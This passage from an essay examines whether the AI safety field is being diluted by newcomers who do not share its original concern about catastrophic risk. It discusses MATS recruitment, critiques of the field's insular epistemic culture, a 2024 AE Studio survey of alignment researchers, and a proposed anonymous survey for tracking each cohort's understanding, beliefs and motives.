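Teaching people to worry doesn't reliably solve this problem. One commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The person whom the commenter most clearly influenced arrived uninterested in AI safety and left intending to work on it, but a few months later quit their job to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The commenter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm.

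Some of the people who built the leading AI companies had also taken the old arguments seriously. In an interview for Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the movement who now criticizes it, argued that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg founded DeepMind because they had accepted the idea that superintelligence would be the turning point of human history. Habryka began his reply to Kidd by suggesting that the central examples of founders in AI safety were the people behind Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. If he is right, people can share the original concern and still do what he most fears.

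Curiosity about intelligence isn't much of a safeguard either, because someone who mainly wants to know how minds work can pursue that by building more powerful AI systems, and be paid very well for it.

Sharing the field's original concern probably matters more in jobs that give people more freedom. An engineer who builds testing tools for a team that has chosen its problem well can be useful without any view on extinction. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* also allows for this possibility, although most of it argues for better understanding. A founder, a grantmaker or a researcher who picks their own problems has to decide what would reduce the danger, and may not find out for years whether they chose well. One first-time commenter on Kidd's essay pointed out that banks and trading firms cope with many ambitious applicants, so AI safety might have to accept some loss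 of trust as it grows. But the commenter conceded that AI safety has worse feedback, which makes it harder to notice when someone is only trying to look good.

### A field with one reading list

Earlier entrants had not all thought the arguments through, though the dilution worry can make it sound as if they had. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, first drafted in December 2022, describes people in reading groups who skim the texts and come to believe the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Others notice that they are confused and believe the conclusions anyway. Both groups would share the field's original concern, but they might do no better than Habryka's fellows if asked to explain it.

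Critics outside the field have gone further. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jazwinska and colleagues argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others with similar ideas have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine how this happens through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who learns everything about the danger of AI from one set of people. The student joins a club that reads *Superintelligence*, goes on to the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers from the same forums.

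Ahmed also told Hendrix about some less committed entrants. Computer science professors took money from the Future Fund, FTX's short-lived grantmaking arm, to buy themselves out of teaching, and thought of it as just another grant. Other people wore effective altruist merchandise but told her they liked the community without agreeing with all its ideas. She had met such people even before the paper was written. So people were already joining the field for money and company when it had few jobs, and today's newcomers may differ from them mainly in being more numerous.

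This criticism is about how beliefs spread, and beliefs that spread through a close group can still be true. Medical students also learn from a common set of textbooks. Ahmed and her colleagues mostly make the more modest claim that people need to understand this culture to evaluate what it produces. But if people all learned that AI is dangerous from the same few authors, such as Bostrom, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached that conclusion independently.

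*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) agrees that the field risks becoming a monoculture, but criticizes Ahmed and her colleagues for not setting any minimum standards for research. It proposes a code requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose how they tried to break their own results. Outsiders could then check the claims of any close-knit group that still formed.

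*Whose Safety?* (2026) is much more hostile. Drawing on work by Timnit Gebru and Torres, it traces the movement's ideas back to eugenics, and it objects that AI companies design their safety frameworks internally, without democratic debate or consultation with the communities affected. Recruiting more people and giving them the same books wouldn't answer this objection. Milder criticism comes from people closer to the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may not achieve its goals without a broader base.

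Part of the disagreement is about how to define AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field as dealing only or mainly with catastrophes. The father who rang Jen about a teenager's suicide didn't share the field's concern by that definition, but he already did by a wider one that includes accidents, misuse and other harm from AI.

The two worries need different remedies, and some remedies for one make the other worse. MATS scores applicants on how closely they agree with a reference ranking of AI risks, which probably keeps out some people who have never thought about the subject but may also keep out people who have thought about it carefully and disagree. Asking applicants to explain the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and then to give the best objection to it, would show whether they understood it without requiring them to accept it.

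### What alignment researchers believed in 2024

The best available survey comes from AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists surveyed in spring 2024. Only about 40% of the researchers had been involved for two years or more, so most had started around 2022 or later.

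These researchers cared about the danger. About two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development, and most didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment. They were most enthusiastic about testing models and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory, which fits the shift towards experiments that Kidd and Habryka both described. They generally didn't expect human-level AI within five years, though many have probably changed their minds since.

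AE Studio reports that its main results held when it applied stricter criteria for whom to include. Wherever it divided the effective altruists by years in the movement, the two groups did not differ significantly in how promising they considered work on AI risk. This suggests that newcomers and veterans thought alike, although the comparisons could have missed smaller differences. With about 50 researchers on one side of the two-year line and 75 on the other, support for a pause would have had to differ by around 17 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

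A worse problem is that AE Studio recruited nearly all participants through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The newcomers Habryka was worried about, who had gone straight from a computer science degree to a fellowship and never read either site, would have been unlikely to take part.

However, the survey gives a reason to distrust everyone's impressions. AE Studio also asked respondents to guess what their colleagues believed. The researchers judged each other's taste in research well, but wrongly thought most of their colleagues expected human-level AI within five years. They also expected others to see safety and capabilities research as incompatible, when most disagreed. If people in the field can be so wrong about their peers, both a guess that half of a MATS round can't explain the risk and a confident denial of it could be far off.

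In their written answers, some of the researchers described their community as small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. Ahmed and her colleagues evidently weren't alone in this complaint. But a language model summarized those answers, so the summary gives little idea of how many people felt this way.

### Asking every cohort the same questions

To find out whether newcomers have changed, programmes would have to survey each cohort at the same stages, ideally in its first week, at the end, and two years later. Comparing this year's fellows with people who started in 2022 would be misleading, because the 2022 entrants have had four years to read and talk about the danger, and those who stopped caring may have left. Rejected applicants should get the same questions, because otherwise a change in whom MATS picks could look like a change in who is interested.

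The survey should be anonymous, come after admission decisions, and treat understanding, belief and motive separately, since a person can easily have one without the others:

- **Understanding.** Without looking anything up, explain why AI might cause human extinction, and then give the strongest objection. The graders shouldn't know which year an answer comes from.
- **Belief.** How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction this century? The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to others, and a survey should do the same.
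- **Motive.** Why did you choose this programme over your next-best option? Would you take a job making AI more capable if it paid twice as much?
- **Sources.** Which books, courses and people shaped your view, and have you read a serious critic of it?
- **Colleagues.** What share of your cohort would give the same answers as you?

If the answers about sources became more varied while the explanations stayed good, the field would be broadening without losing its knowledge. If the explanations got worse as mentors' ratings rose, Habryka would have been right about what MATS was selecting for.

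The two-year follow-up would matter most, because it could compare people's stated motives with the jobs they later took. The survey can stay anonymous and still link each person's answers if they make up a code and use it every time. If fellows who came for the interesting research were no more likely to end up making AI more capable than those who came out of worry about AI, programmes would have much less reason to care why people apply.
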